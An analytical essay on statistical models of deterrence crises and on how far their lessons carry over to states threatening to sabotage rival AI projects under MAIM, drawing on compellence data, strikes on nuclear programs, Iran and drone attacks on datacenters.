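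The case for not humiliating the challenger is somewhat stronger, though each piece of evidence is weak. Firm-but-flexible diplomacy is associated with success, ultimatums tend to precede longer crises, and past bullying may make the next threat less effective. However, Huth's diplomatic variable again combines two opposite mistakes, bullying and giving way. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes coercion from reassurance, which means signaling that one's goals are compatible with the other side's. A firm-but-flexible defender has to do both at once. It can make the threat in public and negotiate the compromise in private, as long as the challenger's leaders can give their domestic audience a reason for stopping.

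## Combining the factors into an estimate

After judging each factor separately, an analyst has to combine them into an estimate of whether the threat will work. The simplest tool is Fearon's five-factor equation, fitted to the 58 crises.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.04 | Not reported |
| Ratio of local forces (immediate balance) | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Minor-power challenger, major-power defender | 2.29 | 1.00 |
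| Tit-for-tat | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Firm-but-flexible | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Earlier crisis between the two | −1.91 | 0.97 |

The analyst multiplies the first coefficient after the constant by the ratio of forces, adds the other coefficients that apply, and uses the logit formula to convert the total into a probability.

| Crisis | Sum | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers, earlier crisis, equal local forces, neither bargaining policy | −1.04 + 0.86 − 1.91 | −2.09 | 11% |
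| The same, with the defender's local forces doubled | −1.04 + 1.72 − 1.91 | −1.23 | 23% |
| The same as the first, with both bargaining policies | −1.04 + 0.86 − 1.91 + 1.56 + 1.38 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Minor challenger, major defender, no earlier crisis, equal local forces, neither policy | −1.04 + 0.86 + 2.29 | 2.11 | 89% |

In the first crisis, a defender relying on troops alone would need about 3.4 times the challenger's local forces to have an even chance of success. The 11 percent estimate is for an unusually bad position. The typical defender used tit-for-tat, which alone raises the chance of success to 37 percent, close to the 42 percent success rate among all crises except those in which a minor power challenged a major one.

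### How wide the ranges are

Fearon gives no standard error for the constant and doesn't report how the errors in the different coefficients are related. So an analyst can calculate a range for the effect of a change, but not for the starting figure of 11 percent.

If we take the 11 percent as exact, the 95 percent range after doubling local forces runs from 10 to 43 percent. With both bargaining policies, it runs from 22 to 95 percent, assuming the errors in their coefficients are unrelated. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to between 15 and 97 percent.

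The starting figure of 11 percent is uncertain too. If its score had a standard error of 1, similar to the standard errors of several coefficients, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 47 percent.

The estimate also depends on the choice of equation. Fearon fitted other equations to the same crises, and they give different estimates for two states of similar rank that have met in a crisis before and have equal forces, both locally and after mobilization.

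| Equation | Neither policy | Local forces doubled | Both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 11% | 23% | 70% |
| Seven factors, last crisis a stalemate | 29% | 55% | 93% |
| Seven factors, last crisis a put-down by the defender | 12% | 29% | 82% |
| Seven factors, last crisis a diplomatic defeat for the defender | 6% | 17% | 70% |
| Nine factors, with no alliance, shared border, trade or arms supplies | 1% | 1% | 93% |

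The starting estimate varies from 1 to 29 percent, but in every row the two bargaining policies raise it more than doubling local forces does. This ranking is more dependable than any single percentage. But the equations share the same cases and coding, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of the ranking.

### The strategic probit, step by step

Fearon's equations treat the outcome as a single event, while Signorino and Tarar model two decisions, the challenger's and the defender's. Their method, a strategic probit, starts with the defender's decision because the challenger has to anticipate it.

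1. Add up the factors that affect the defender's value for war, compared with giving way. Call the total *D*. The chance that the defender fights is *p* = Φ(*D* / √2), where Φ is the curve that turns a probit score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 percent, and a score of 1 gives 84 percent.

2. Calculate what the challenger can expect from attacking. If *W* is its value for war and *G* its value for an attack that the defender doesn't resist, the expected value is *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *G*.

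3. Compare this with *S*, the challenger's value for leaving things as they are. The chance of an attack is Φ of the difference, divided by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 1).

4. Multiply the chance of an attack by *p* to get the chance of war, and by 1 − *p* to get the chance that the defender gives way. What remains is the chance that deterrence succeeds.

The second and third steps use the same comparison as the classical theory, but with values taken from the data. The divisors account for each government's private information about its own values, which the model treats as random.

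A factor can therefore influence the challenger through the challenger's own value for war, through *p*, or through both, as local forces do. Whether the defender is a democracy affects only *p*, but a challenger that expects more resistance still has less reason to attack.

The three hypothetical crises described earlier, which Signorino and Tarar call "minimal", "low" and "moderate", show how the steps work. All three are set in 1937. The defender has no nuclear weapons or alliance with the protégé and uses neither bargaining policy. In the low case, all three force ratios are 0.75, and trade and arms supplies both score 2 on scales that go up to 10. The defender's total is

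*D* = −10.98 + (5.49 × 0.75) + (4.17 × 0.75) − (1.76 × 2) + (4.86 × 2) = 2.47

This gives a 96 percent chance that the defender fights. The challenger values war at −13.3 and an unopposed attack at 13.5, so its expected value from attacking is −12.2. Its value for the existing situation is even lower in the model, at −23.2, so it almost certainly attacks.

| | Minimal | Low | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
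| All three force ratios | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Trade and arms scores | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that the defender would fight | 2% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Challenger's expected value from attacking | 13.1 | −12.2 | −24.4 |
| Challenger's value for the existing situation | −23.2 | −23.2 | −23.2 |
| Chance of an attack | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 24% |
| Chance of war | 2% | 96% | 24% |

The chance of war peaks in the low case, where the defender would fight but the challenger still prefers attacking to the existing situation. (The coefficients as printed give 20 percent for the last figure in the table, because of rounding.)

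Most of the −23.2 comes from the date. The model includes a time trend that lowers the value the challenger places on the existing situation by 0.35 for every year after 1885, and Signorino and Tarar say they can't explain it without further historical research. With the same coefficients, the model would predict almost certain deterrence success for the low case if it took place in 1885, and almost certain war for the moderate case if it took place in 1983. An analyst who applied the model to a crisis today would have to extend this unexplained trend by more than 40 years.

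### Why the original coefficients are too large

Crisman-Cox, Gasparyan and Signorino (2023), in *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*, found a more general problem with the estimates, called separation, which occurs when some combination of factors perfectly predicts an outcome in the sample. For example, if every defender with an alliance fought in a small data set, the model would keep fitting better as the coefficient for alliances grew. No value would be best, so the computer would stop at an arbitrary large number.

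Crisman-Cox and colleagues found evidence of separation in four of the five checks they ran on the 58 crises. For example, the original coefficient for an alliance in the defender's decision was about 13, but raising it past 20 improves the fit. They therefore refitted the model with a penalty that pulls very large coefficients toward zero.

| Factor | Original coefficient (standard error) | Corrected coefficient (standard error) |
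|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, in the challenger's value for the existing situation | 17.33 (7.26) | 2.47 (1.04) |
| Immediate balance, in the challenger's value for war | −12.57 (5.29) | −1.43 (1.10) |
| Alliance, in the challenger's value for war | 12.68 (5.26) | 2.53 (1.37) |
| Nuclear weapons, in the defender's value for war | 6.65 (2.64) | 2.41 (1.10) |
| Arms supplies, in the defender's value for war | −1.76 (0.87) | −0.29 (0.23) |

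Apart from the constants, the model has 18 coefficients. Nine were statistically significant at the 5 percent level in the original version, but only two are significant after the correction: tit-for-tat, and the effect of nuclear weapons on the defender's willingness to fight. The model's findings about alliances, arms supplies and past stalemates may still be true, but they have much weaker support than the original estimates suggested.

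The findings about democracy are weaker still. As a check, Crisman-Cox and colleagues also corrected a simpler two-step method from Bas, Signorino and Walker's *Statistical Backwards Induction* (2007). This method first estimates the defender's decision from the crises in which the challenger attacked, then uses the results to estimate the challenger's decision. The two corrected methods give the same sign for 18 of the 21 coefficients, constants included. They give opposite signs for the effect of democracy on how much challengers value the existing situation and on how willing defenders are to fight.

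In a supplement, Crisman-Cox and colleagues (2022) tested the methods on simulated outcomes. They kept the real characteristics of the crises, treated the corrected coefficients as true, and generated new outcomes 500 times. The original method's typical error for the tit-for-tat coefficient was more than 200 times as large as the corrected method's. This shows how badly the original method can perform on data like these, but it doesn't show that the corrected coefficients are right.

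### Does strengthening a weak defender still raise the risk of war?

With the corrected coefficients, the chance of war in the three hypothetical crises is 27, 58 and 12 percent. The risk still rises and then falls, but less sharply than before.

To isolate the effect of forces, an analyst can change only the three force ratios and keep everything else as in the minimal case. The published coefficients then imply the following figures, some of which could be off by about six points because of rounding.

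| Force ratios | War, original | War, corrected | Defender gives way, corrected | Challenger holds back, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 1.25 | 99% | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 24% | 4% | 72% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% |

In both the original and corrected estimates, bringing a weak defender up to parity makes war more likely, and giving it a clear advantage makes war less likely. The original estimates exaggerate how sharply the risk of war changes. At a ratio of 1.25, they imply that war is almost certain, while the corrected estimates put it at about even odds.

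The data can't precisely estimate the size of this effect, and an analyst who ignores how each side anticipates the other may also get its direction wrong. *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* (Signorino and Yilmaz 2003) shows that ordinary regressions can reverse the direction of the true effect in such cases.

Researchers disagree about whether avoiding such errors requires a specialized statistical model. *In Defense of Comparative Statics* (Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn 2007) proposes a simpler approach based on comparative statics, which means working out how behavior should change when one input changes. *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (Signorino 2007) agrees that analysts can apply comparative statics to strategic models but says several of the first paper's claims need clarification. With only 58 crises, a simpler method has the advantage of needing less data.

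### Good fit is not forecasting skill

Signorino and Tarar's original model matches the challenger's choice in 56 of the 58 crises and the full outcome in 54. Always guessing that the challenger would hold back would have been right in 34 crises. But a model with 21 coefficients can fit its original cases well without being able to predict new ones.

The part of the model describing the defender rests on especially little data, because its nine coefficients concern a decision that researchers can observe in only 24 crises. Signorino and Tarar also tried four versions of the model and dropped the insignificant factors from the one they reported, so they used the same data to help choose the factors and to estimate their coefficients.

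Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, point out that powerful statistical models are especially prone to fitting the quirks of a sample. The usual safeguard is to test a model on cases that were not used to fit it. Signorino and Tarar did this for three crises, the two between the Soviet Union and Japan and the Berlin blockade, and the model predicted all three correctly. But they chose these as case studies, and three is too few to show much. A method that was right only 37 percent of the time would get all three right about one time in twenty. A better test would be to leave out each of the 58 crises in turn, refit the model to the rest and predict the one left out.

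Two studies of other conflict data give reasons not to assume that a statistically significant coefficient will produce good forecasts. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of two states' military capabilities predicts how disputes end barely better than random guessing. Their own measure, built from the same underlying data with machine learning, did far better. *The perils of policy by p-value* compares the statistical significance of each factor in two influential models of civil war with how much it helps prediction, and finds that significance can be a misleading guide to predictive value. Neither study tests Huth's local balance of forces.

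Even a model that predicted the outcomes of new crises well would leave out the challenger's initial decision whether to make a threat. Suppose a defender moves from half the challenger's forces to parity, and the chance of war in a crisis rises from 27 to 56 percent, as in the corrected estimates. If the stronger army also cuts the yearly chance of a challenge from 10 to 4 percent, the yearly risk of war falls from 2.7 to 2.2 percent. The model can't be used to estimate whether challenges would fall by that much, so its results are not a reason to keep a defender weak in peacetime.

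### Rules for using the estimates

An estimate should start from the success rate among similar crises. Deterrence succeeded in 18 of the 20 crises in which a minor power challenged a major one. Even if new crises of this type resembled the old ones, the 95 percent range for that rate would be about 70 to 97 percent. If an equation gives a figure far outside such a range, the analyst should be able to name the factor responsible and explain why it deserves so much weight.

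It is better to compare ranges than single figures. For the two major powers in the first example, it is fair to say that a threat with neither bargaining policy would probably fail and that using both would substantially improve its chances, but misleading to say that they raise the chance of success by 59 points. The ranges should be even wider for a crisis unlike any of the 58, such as one over an AI project.

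Varying one factor at a time shows which assumptions affect the estimate most. The next step is to change together the factors that would change together in practice. Suppose the defender in the first example has only half the challenger's local forces, which gives it a 7 percent chance of deterring the challenger. Raising the ratio to parity increases the chance to 11 percent, while coding the response as tit-for-tat without changing the ratio increases it to 28 percent. A defender that sends troops to match the challenger's may both reach parity and qualify as tit-for-tat, which gives an estimate of 37 percent.

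An estimate should give the chance that the threat succeeds separately from the chance that war is avoided. In the corrected estimates, a defender with half the challenger's forces avoids war 73 percent of the time, almost always by giving way. A defender with 1.5 times the challenger's forces avoids war 76 percent of the time, almost always because the challenger holds back. A government that looked only at the risk of war would see little difference between the two cases.

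## Checking whether a threat against an AI project fits the evidence

All 58 crises involved a threat to attack a state or territory. A government that threatens a rival's AI project would be trying to stop research, so an analyst has to check how far the lessons of those crises apply and whether other historical threats are more similar.

### The threat in MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will not let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it, and either would threaten their survival. The authors expect states to disable rivals' projects to build it before they are finished, and hope the prospect of sabotage will discourage states from starting them. This reasoning underlies Mutual Assured AI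 Malfunction (MAIM).

The main parties are the United States and China, and each both makes threats and develops AI. The threatened measures escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on datacenters, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

The forbidden act is less precisely defined. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They accept some ambiguity about where the line falls and expect governments to clarify the line through talks.

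### Where the roles match and where they don't

The threatener takes the defender's place and the developer takes the challenger's. The four decisions of a classical crisis then carry over fairly well.

| Decision | In the 58 crises | In a crisis over an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| First | The challenger threatens to attack | The developer starts or prepares a project that the threatener considers dangerous |
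| Second | The defender threatens to resist | The threatener warns that it will sabotage or attack the project |
| Third | The challenger attacks or holds back | The developer continues or stops |
| Fourth | The defender fights or gives way | The threatener attacks or lets the project go on |

The decisions themselves differ considerably. Huth and Russett count a crisis in their data only if the challenger overtly threatens force. An AI developer makes no such threat, so a crisis over AI would not qualify. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could still regard a bid for AI dominance as an act of war. They concede that few people see it that way yet, but expect norms to change. Until then, a developer can plausibly present itself as the victim of an unprovoked threat.

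The fourth decision differs even more. The defenders in the 58 crises had to fight only after the challenger attacked, while a state threatening an AI project would have to use force first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation.

The threatener is also protecting itself rather than a protégé, which makes this direct deterrence. The historical measures of alliance, trade and arms supplies between a defender and its protégé therefore don't apply. This helps the threatener in one respect, because the developer has less reason to doubt that the threatener cares about the outcome.

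Research is also much harder to observe than an invasion. British aircraft never found the Iraqi tanks in 1961, but everyone would have known within hours if the tanks had entered Kuwait. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, points out that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow after training. A foreign government relying on spies knows even less. A developer could also approach the line in steps so small that none clearly justifies an attack.

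Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to notice and disrupt it. They also expect threats to lead to inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the side making the threat needs inspections to know when its threat applies. Anyone who later tried to classify the threat as a success or failure would face the same problem, since a developer that seems to have stopped may only have hidden its work.

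Both sides may have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do. Huth's nuclear variable doesn't separate these cases from ones where only the defender had them.

Finally, the payoffs differ. A challenger that backed down in a classical crisis avoided a war, which was usually far worse for it than retreating. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, critics led by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman argue that an AI developer would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it attacked, because it loses the project either way.

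The classical inequality shows why this matters. Suppose a completed project is worth 100 to the developer and stopping is worth 0.

| If the developer continues and the threatener attacks | Value to the developer | Chance of attack needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| The attack destroys the project and wastes some money | −5 | 95% |
| The attack only delays the project | 40 | No chance is high enough |
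| The attack also does heavy damage elsewhere | −100 | 50% |

MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delay, and concludes that MAIM would have to rely on attacks outside AI, which carry a greater risk of escalation. The other way to strengthen the threat is to make stopping more attractive. If the threatener stopped too, making stopping worth 30 to the developer instead of 0, a two-in-three chance of attack would be enough in the first row.

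Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against a developer determined to continue. The developer would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods if the threatener reserved its harshest threats for the riskiest ones. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM, but it sets a lower standard than the deterrence literature, where a threat succeeds only if the challenger holds back.

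### Deterrence or compellence?

If the project is already running, a threat to make the developer stop may be compellence rather than deterrence. Many scholars believe compellence is harder, so this distinction affects how much success an analyst should expect.

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, classifies a threat as compellent rather than deterrent if it demands a material change in the existing situation. In 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this compellence because Washington had already approved the advance. Sechser leaves it out of the compellence data because American troops had not yet crossed.

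By that test, a warning not to begin an intelligence recursion is deterrence, even if the developer has approved the plan and built the datacenter, because the developer can comply by carrying on as before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes mutual threats of sabotage as a deterrence regime, because the expected consequences are supposed to keep states from breaking a norm.

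One could call MAIM compellence because its demands go further than this. A developer that has already begun automated research would have to stop. A demand for inspections would also require it to act, and Sechser counts a demand to accept weapons inspectors as compellence. MIRI adds that progress toward automated research is gradual, so the two governments may never agree on when the developer departed from the status quo. Lebow and Stein similarly objected that, in the 58 crises, a threat could look like deterrence to one side and compellence to the other.

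A threat against an AI project can be deterrence or compellence, depending on what it demands. "Do not take this step" is deterrence as long as the developer has not yet taken the step and both sides can recognize it. "Shut this down" and "let our inspectors in" are compellence. A late warning can change from deterrence to compellence without any change in its wording, because research continues while governments argue. An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of compliance separately for each demand.

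Sechser lists several reasons why compellence might be harder than deterrence. Schelling thought compellent threats less believable because the threatener has to make the first move. Others argue that giving in to them invites further demands, that it is more humiliating, and that people resist losing what they already have. Schelling's reason applies to MAIM even if one calls it deterrence, because the threatener would still have to strike first.

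### The record of compellent threats

Sechser's data cover 210 episodes from the end of the First World War to 2001. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser excludes threats between states already at war, and demands to accept a seizure that has already happened. Probable bluffs stay in, because they often become obvious only in hindsight. (Sechser calls the state making the demand the "challenger", the reverse of the usage for deterrence crises, so "threatener" is clearer here.)

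The data record whether the target complied separately from what the threatener later took by force. For example, Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the threat failed even though the war that followed forced Iraq out.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. The 58 deterrence crises had a 59 percent success rate, but this doesn't show that compellence is harder, because the two rates define success differently and governments chose when to make both kinds of threat. Sechser's 41 percent excludes partial compliance, while Huth and Russett's successes can include crises in which the challenger won minor concessions.

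| Situation | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Threatener had higher military spending than the target | 59 of 163 (36%) |
| Threatener had lower military spending | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Threatener had a nuclear advantage over the target | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| No nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Threatener mobilized or staged conspicuous maneuvers | 81 of 162 (50%) |
| No such demonstration | 6 of 48 (13%) |

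The figures on spending and nuclear weapons are the opposite of what we would expect if strength made threats work. Sechser suggests the explanation from *Goliath's Curse*, that giving in to a strong state is worse for the target's reputation. Selection could also produce this pattern, because a weak state probably makes a threat only when it has unusually good reason to expect success, while a strong state may get its way with compliant targets without threatening them and so end up threatening mainly the stubborn ones. Sechser presents the figures as simple comparisons that don't control for other factors, so they can't show which explanation is right.

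The data are a reason not to assume that a developer will comply just because the threatener is stronger. A government that halted its leading AI project under threat and then opened its datacenters to a rival would have good reason to worry that the rival would demand more.

The data also fit threats against AI projects only loosely. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of states consist of two major powers. The group without a nuclear advantage mixes nuclear rivals with states that had no nuclear weapons, so its 46 percent success rate can't be used to predict whether a threat by the United States against China, or the reverse, would succeed. Territory was at issue in 123 of the episodes, and research is easier to hide than territory.

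### Attacks on nuclear programs

Threats and attacks against nuclear programs are a closer match for threats against AI projects, because they also aim to stop a rival from developing a technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws on the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the American debate in the 1960s about China's bomb.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and 2007, and seriously considered doing so several other times.

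| Program | What other states did | Result, or reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| German heavy water plant in Norway, 1942–1944 | Britain and its allies raided and bombed it | A large raid in 1943 delayed production by a few months |
| China, early 1960s | The United States considered air strikes and Taiwanese saboteurs | Held back partly because of the military costs; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
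| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered strikes | No attack; China already had nuclear weapons |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor | The raid destroyed the reactor; its wider effect is disputed |
| Pakistan, 1982–1987 | India planned a raid with Israel | Held back partly for fear of condemnation |
| Iraq, 1991 | The United States bombed many facilities | Some survived, partly because Washington didn't know about them |
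| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared to risk war | A temporary agreement; North Korea tested bombs in 2006 and 2009 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed an unfinished reactor | Heavy damage; Syria bulldozed the site |

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) analyzed all the attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for such attacks, that they could identify from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to target a program when they thought its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter them.

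A history of violent conflict between the two states is one of the main sources of such fears. In Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), the coefficient for this history is 2.845 (standard error 1.006). A 2020 reproduction obtained the same figures from the original data and code, so a calculation error is unlikely, but it did not test the result on new cases.

The finding about the consequences of attacking is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own examples. India worried about condemnation, the United States worried about the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". One possible explanation is that the statistical study counts attacks and serious plans together. Fear of the consequences may stop a government from attacking without stopping it from drawing up plans.

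Leaders also differ in their willingness to use preventive force. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark uses archives instead of statistics to compare how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers dealt with nuclear programs in five countries. Whitlark finds that a leader's outlook explains the choice of preventive force better than institutions do. An ISSF review of Whitlark's earlier article describes how leaders take office with beliefs about proliferation already formed, so even a looming threat doesn't lead all of them to consider war. An estimate for an AI crisis should therefore depend on who governs the threatening state as well as how dangerous the project looks.

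This research is much more useful for estimating whether a threatener would attack than whether a developer would stop when threatened. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria came as surprises, so neither government had a specific warning to obey. The data would also miss any state that never started a program because it feared an attack. North Korea in 1994 is a better test of a threat, but it also received a diplomatic bargain, so nobody can say how much the threat contributed.

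Historical evidence is most limited for nuclear-armed states, the developers that MAIM is mainly about. States have considered striking nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did with China, but the only such attack that Fuhrmann describes is Iraq's missile fire at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war, which missed by a wide margin. The states without nuclear weapons whose programs were attacked were all undemocratic. An American attack on a Chinese AI project would therefore be almost without precedent because China has nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on an American project would differ even more from the attacks on those states because the United States is both nuclear-armed and democratic.

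The number of targets an attacker would have to hit also matters. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single main facility, while Fuhrmann listed six important sites in Iran and thought an attack there would be less likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are exposed because the largest datacenters are too big and hot to bury easily. MIRI answers that AI hardware is spread over many sites and operators, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

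### Iran since 2025

When Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM in September 2025, they compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Events since then have made Iran the most detailed recent case.

American and Israeli leaders had talked publicly for years about using force against Iran. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which planned to inspect it the next day. The inspection did not go ahead because Israel began bombing Iran on June 13. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day Israeli and American campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

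A larger war followed in February 2026. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum meant to end the war (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). In early December, talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. By June, the war had already killed thousands of people and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hussain's *No victory, no defeat* (2026).

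The attacks set the program back, by three to five years according to Ben-Yishai's *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026). But Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports expert warnings that Iran may still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if processed further.

Outsiders also know less about the program than before. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore the agency's access. In December the head of Iran's nuclear program said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's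 expertise would let it rebuild, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran* (2026).

Iran has not accepted the inspections demanded by states that have already bombed it twice, though few threats could be more believable than theirs. A credible threat is evidently not enough if the target doubts that complying will protect it. Iran had reason to doubt this, since the first bombs fell on the day of a planned inspection. An AI developer weighing a demand for inspections would also look for assurances that complying would protect it.

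Before 2025, threats failed to compel Iran to give up enrichment. But Ray Takeyh, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, notes that Khamenei expanded the program gradually without building a weapon, partly because he respected American power and knew that foreign spies had penetrated his intelligence services. If Takeyh is right, the same threats may have helped deter Iran from building one. This is one analyst's reading of a leader's motives, but it supports the idea that a threat against a step the developer has not yet taken is more likely to work than a demand to dismantle what it already has.

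Takeyh also expects Iran to replace its large plants with many small workshops that are harder to find. AI developers might adapt to threats as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not halt it permanently.

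Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the 2026 war was also about its missiles, its air defenses and its government, so we can't attribute its refusal to comply to the nuclear demands alone. The estimated delay doesn't carry over to AI. A delay of three to five years might satisfy Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope to delay superintelligence for some years while governments work out a verification system. But Iran has to rebuild enrichment plants, while a developer whose training run has been corrupted can return to the last good copy, as MIRI points out. Delaying AI by years would probably require destroying large numbers of chips or cutting off the supply of new ones.

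## Rating each factor for a threat against an AI project

Each factor from the crisis research has some counterpart in a confrontation over AI. To rate a factor, an analyst has to identify its counterpart, judge whether it makes the developer more likely to stop, and decide how much to trust those answers. Most of the new evidence is about whether an attacker can reach AI hardware and keep it disabled, because several countries at war attacked datacenters in 2026.

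### Reaching a project and delaying it

In a threat against an AI project, the local balance of forces corresponds to the threatener's ability to disable the project's datacenters, chips and power supply for long enough to matter.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though Iran may not have aimed at it. Georgia Tech calls the strikes the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial datacenters in wartime. The Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September.

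In October, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian datacenters in eleven days. Three belonged to the internet company Yandex, one belonged to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and one served the social network VKontakte. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six datacenters, but not three in four days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* adds that Yandex's supercomputers run on American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace.

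These attacks are strong evidence that a few drones can put a datacenter out of action for months, but weaker evidence that an attacker could stop a leading AI project. The drones knocked out only parts of the Yandex site at Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes as a campus of 1.4 million square feet. The original plan for Stargate UAE, an AI campus in the Emirates, covered ten square miles, about 200 times that area.

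Copies also limit the damage. Amazon couldn't recover data that customers had kept only at two of the Gulf sites, but most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups. A trained model is also a set of files, so a developer with copies in several places would lose computing capacity but keep the model.

Distance is another problem. Iran and Ukraine attacked targets within range of their drones, in wars they were already fighting. In a March 2025 commentary criticizing MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr restates this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threatener has other options. They say security at most AI labs is lax, and powerful states could block the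 supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

Both claims could be true, because they concern different goals. Stopping all AI development in a country would require hitting hundreds of targets, while stopping one intelligence recursion might require hitting only a few, if it depended on a few giant sites and the threatener knew which ones. But at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, some at several sites, as Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

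The only evidence on a long campaign of sabotage comes from games. A MIRI essay reports that in two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but the essay's author had never seen it halt either project, even with physical attacks. A few games can't show what real governments would do, but they illustrate that two states could sabotage each other for a long time without stopping either project.

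How long a delay has to last depends on the gap between the United States and China. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind in 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the leaders. If China delayed the American labs by six months while its own labs kept working, it would catch up. If the United States delayed China by six months, it would double its lead to a year. If each delayed the other equally, the gap would stay the same.

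Sabotage would therefore most help a state that is close behind. But such a state also has less reason to risk a war, since it may soon catch up anyway.

A threatener may be able to reduce a project's value without delaying it. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The American government might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. But China could easily make such a claim falsely, so American officials would have some reason to ignore it.

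Cyberattacks have another weakness as threats, because a state that shows a rival how it can break into the rival's computers also shows the rival what to repair. Japan did not have this problem in 1937, when it could let the Soviet Union see its troops. The compellent threats in Sechser's data worked much more often when the threatener made visible military preparations, so a threatener that has to hide its best weapon is probably at a serious disadvantage.

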